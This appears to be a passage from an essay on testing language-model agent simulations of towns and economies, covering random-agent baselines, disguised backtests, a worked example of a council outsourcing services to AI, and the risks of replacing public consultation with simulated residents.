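When a simulated town loses its influence, the modeller has to find out why. This is hard because, as Zeng and colleagues argue, the causal link between what language-model agents do and what happens to their society is unclear. Several comparisons can narrow down the cause.

The easiest check is to run the simulation with agents that make no real decisions, such as the coin-tossing households that showed EconAgent's Okun's law did not depend on its language model. Regmi and colleagues' simulated town shows why this check is needed. As the number of tourists rose from its lowest to its highest level, total wages barely changed, at about 264,000 rupees, while business revenue rose from 289,000 to 1,337,000. The share of revenue that went to wages therefore fell from 90% to 20%, which looks like the loss of labour's share that Kulveit and colleagues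 warn about. But any agents who worked the same hours at the same pay would have produced almost the same shares, regardless of their views on tourists. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the design partly explains why prices, at least, hardly moved.

Hu and colleagues ran this kind of check by comparing the language model's choices with random ones, and their main result passed. They measured inequality as the average wage of the top tenth of workers divided by that of the bottom tenth. When a language model made the workers' choices, the ratio after five years was 7.31 with AI in the economy and 6.40 without it. With random choices it was 5.68 with AI and 5.77 without, a difference well within chance. The coded pay cuts alone therefore do not produce the extra inequality, which depends on how the language model responds to AI. This shows only that behaviour matters in the simulation,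 because the language model's choices could still differ from those of Chinese workers.

The next comparison is with a feedback model that uses the same coded rules as the simulation but replaces the agents' decisions with a fitted curve. If this model produces the same loss of influence, readers can inspect and debate its equations. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something the curve leaves out, such as residents persuading one another, which the modeller can look for in the records of their conversations.

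Running a simulation with several language models tests whether a result is specific to one of them. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, the wage ratio rose under all four models, from 5.27 at the start to between 7.66 and 9.82, so the largest increase was nearly twice the smallest. In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, replacing the model changed every outcome they compared.

A backtest on past policies would provide the only comparison with real people. The best test cases are policies that backfired. In 1989, for example, Mexico City banned most cars from the roads one weekday a week, based on their number plates, and many households bought a second car. This case is probably in a language model's training data, so the prompt would need to disguise it. It could describe an unnamed port that uses coloured badges, with no date and altered prices. Williams and colleagues did something similar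 when they gave the virus in Dewberry Hollow an invented name. After the runs, the modeller would ask the language model which real case the description resembles, and discard every case it recognises.

The set also needs policies that worked, since a simulation that always predicts failure would otherwise get a perfect score. With ten of each, someone guessing at random would have a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. A good score would show that the simulated people find some of the workarounds that real people found. It would show less about how people would respond to AI, because no past policy put AI in charge of a town. The closest historical cases may be towns that let a single mine or factory pay most of their taxes.

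### A test for one town

An invented town has 300 municipal staff and a budget of €50 million a year, of which residents pay €35 million in taxes. The council wants an AI system to handle benefits, building permits and tax assessments. It also wants to attract AI-run companies and use their payments to cut residents' taxes. The plan's stated purpose is to give residents better services for less money.

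Before the first run, the analysts write down what would count as disempowerment. They measure influence by the share of residents' objections that change a decision. To test whether residents could regain lost influence, they have the simulated council vote in year ten to take the services back, and the program calculates whether the town can afford it. The policy fails if the share of successful objections has halved and the town can't reverse the plan.

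Ordinary code calculates the staffing and the budget. If a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 105 of the 300 remain after ten years. Suppose the budget has grown to €60 million by then, €36 million from the AI-run companies and €24 million from residents. Residents pay less tax than before, so few have a reason to complain. To take the services back, the town has to hire 195 people at €60,000 each, or €11.7 million a year. It can afford this if the companies stay. If they leave in response, only €12.3 million remains for everything else the town does, including the wages of the existing staff.

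The town's weak finances in year ten follow from the staff losses, payments and hiring costs that the analysts wrote into the code. The language models determine whether residents object, whether officials ask to keep handling some cases themselves, and whether the companies threaten to leave. The analysts could compare the companies' choice with what real companies have done when a town changed its terms.

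They first run the disguised backtest and stop if the simulation does no better than guessing. Otherwise, they use models from three companies for the residents and the same three for the AI system, which gives nine pairings. They run each pairing with ten random seeds, with and without the plan, for a total of 180 runs. The table shows how they would interpret the comparisons if the town loses its influence in the main runs.

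| Comparison | If the loss still appears | If the loss disappears |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | The town was losing influence anyway | The plan contributes to the loss |
| Residents, officials and companies choose at random | The coded accounts produce it | It depends on behaviour |
| Feedback model with the same accounts | An equation is enough to study it | Look for the cause in how agents affect one another |
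| Different language models | It is less likely to be one model's quirk | The simulation supports no conclusion |
| A human contractor instead of the AI system | The problem is outsourcing in general | The problem is specific to AI |

If the loss still appears after the analysts change models, they can test safeguards, such as requiring staff to handle a fifth of all cases or limiting the share of the town's budget that comes from AI-run companies. The council could also check the reasoning behind each safeguard without the simulation. Its finance officer can calculate what would happen if the companies left, and might already have done so if someone had asked.

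### Simulated publics in place of real ones

A council that can simulate its residents may decide that it no longer needs to consult them. Companies can already simulate consumers for market research. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes how a company could use MatrAIx to collect the opinions of a million simulated consumers within hours, instead of running focus groups. It quotes the cognitive scientist Włodzisław Duch, who calls such projects a further step towards the complete manipulation of people.

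In public policy, consulting simulated residents instead of real ones could contribute to the disempowerment that the simulation was supposed to detect. Consultation gives residents some influence partly because officials need to know what they think and have few other ways to find out. If a simulation seems to meet that need, a public meeting looks like a delay and an expense. Simulated residents can't go to court or vote the council out. If they share the digital twins' bias, they would probably approve a council's proposal to hand its services to AI.

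Officials could also use a simulated public to find the wording that provokes the least resistance to a plan, without changing the plan itself. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, warn that companies and governments could use simulated populations for social and political control while presenting this as prediction.

The best reply is that residents could run simulations too. Jaeckel tested Forrester's recommendations by changing the assumptions in his model, and a tenants' group could do the same with a council's plan. Small simulations and average-agent models are cheap enough for such a group to run. The group wouldn't need an accurate forecast to ask the council what happens in year ten if the AI-run companies leave. This might also reduce an imbalance, because companies can already use language models to influence governments. Chaudhary and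 Penn describe a prototype that searches US Congress bills for those that affect a given company and drafts letters asking for changes.

The reply holds only if residents can see what the council's simulation assumes. The council would have to publish its accounts, prompts and code while it could still change the plan, and answer objections from people who ran the simulation differently. Without the accounts, a tenants' group would have to guess how much the AI-run companies pay and how many trained staff remain, and the council could dismiss the group's results for that reason.
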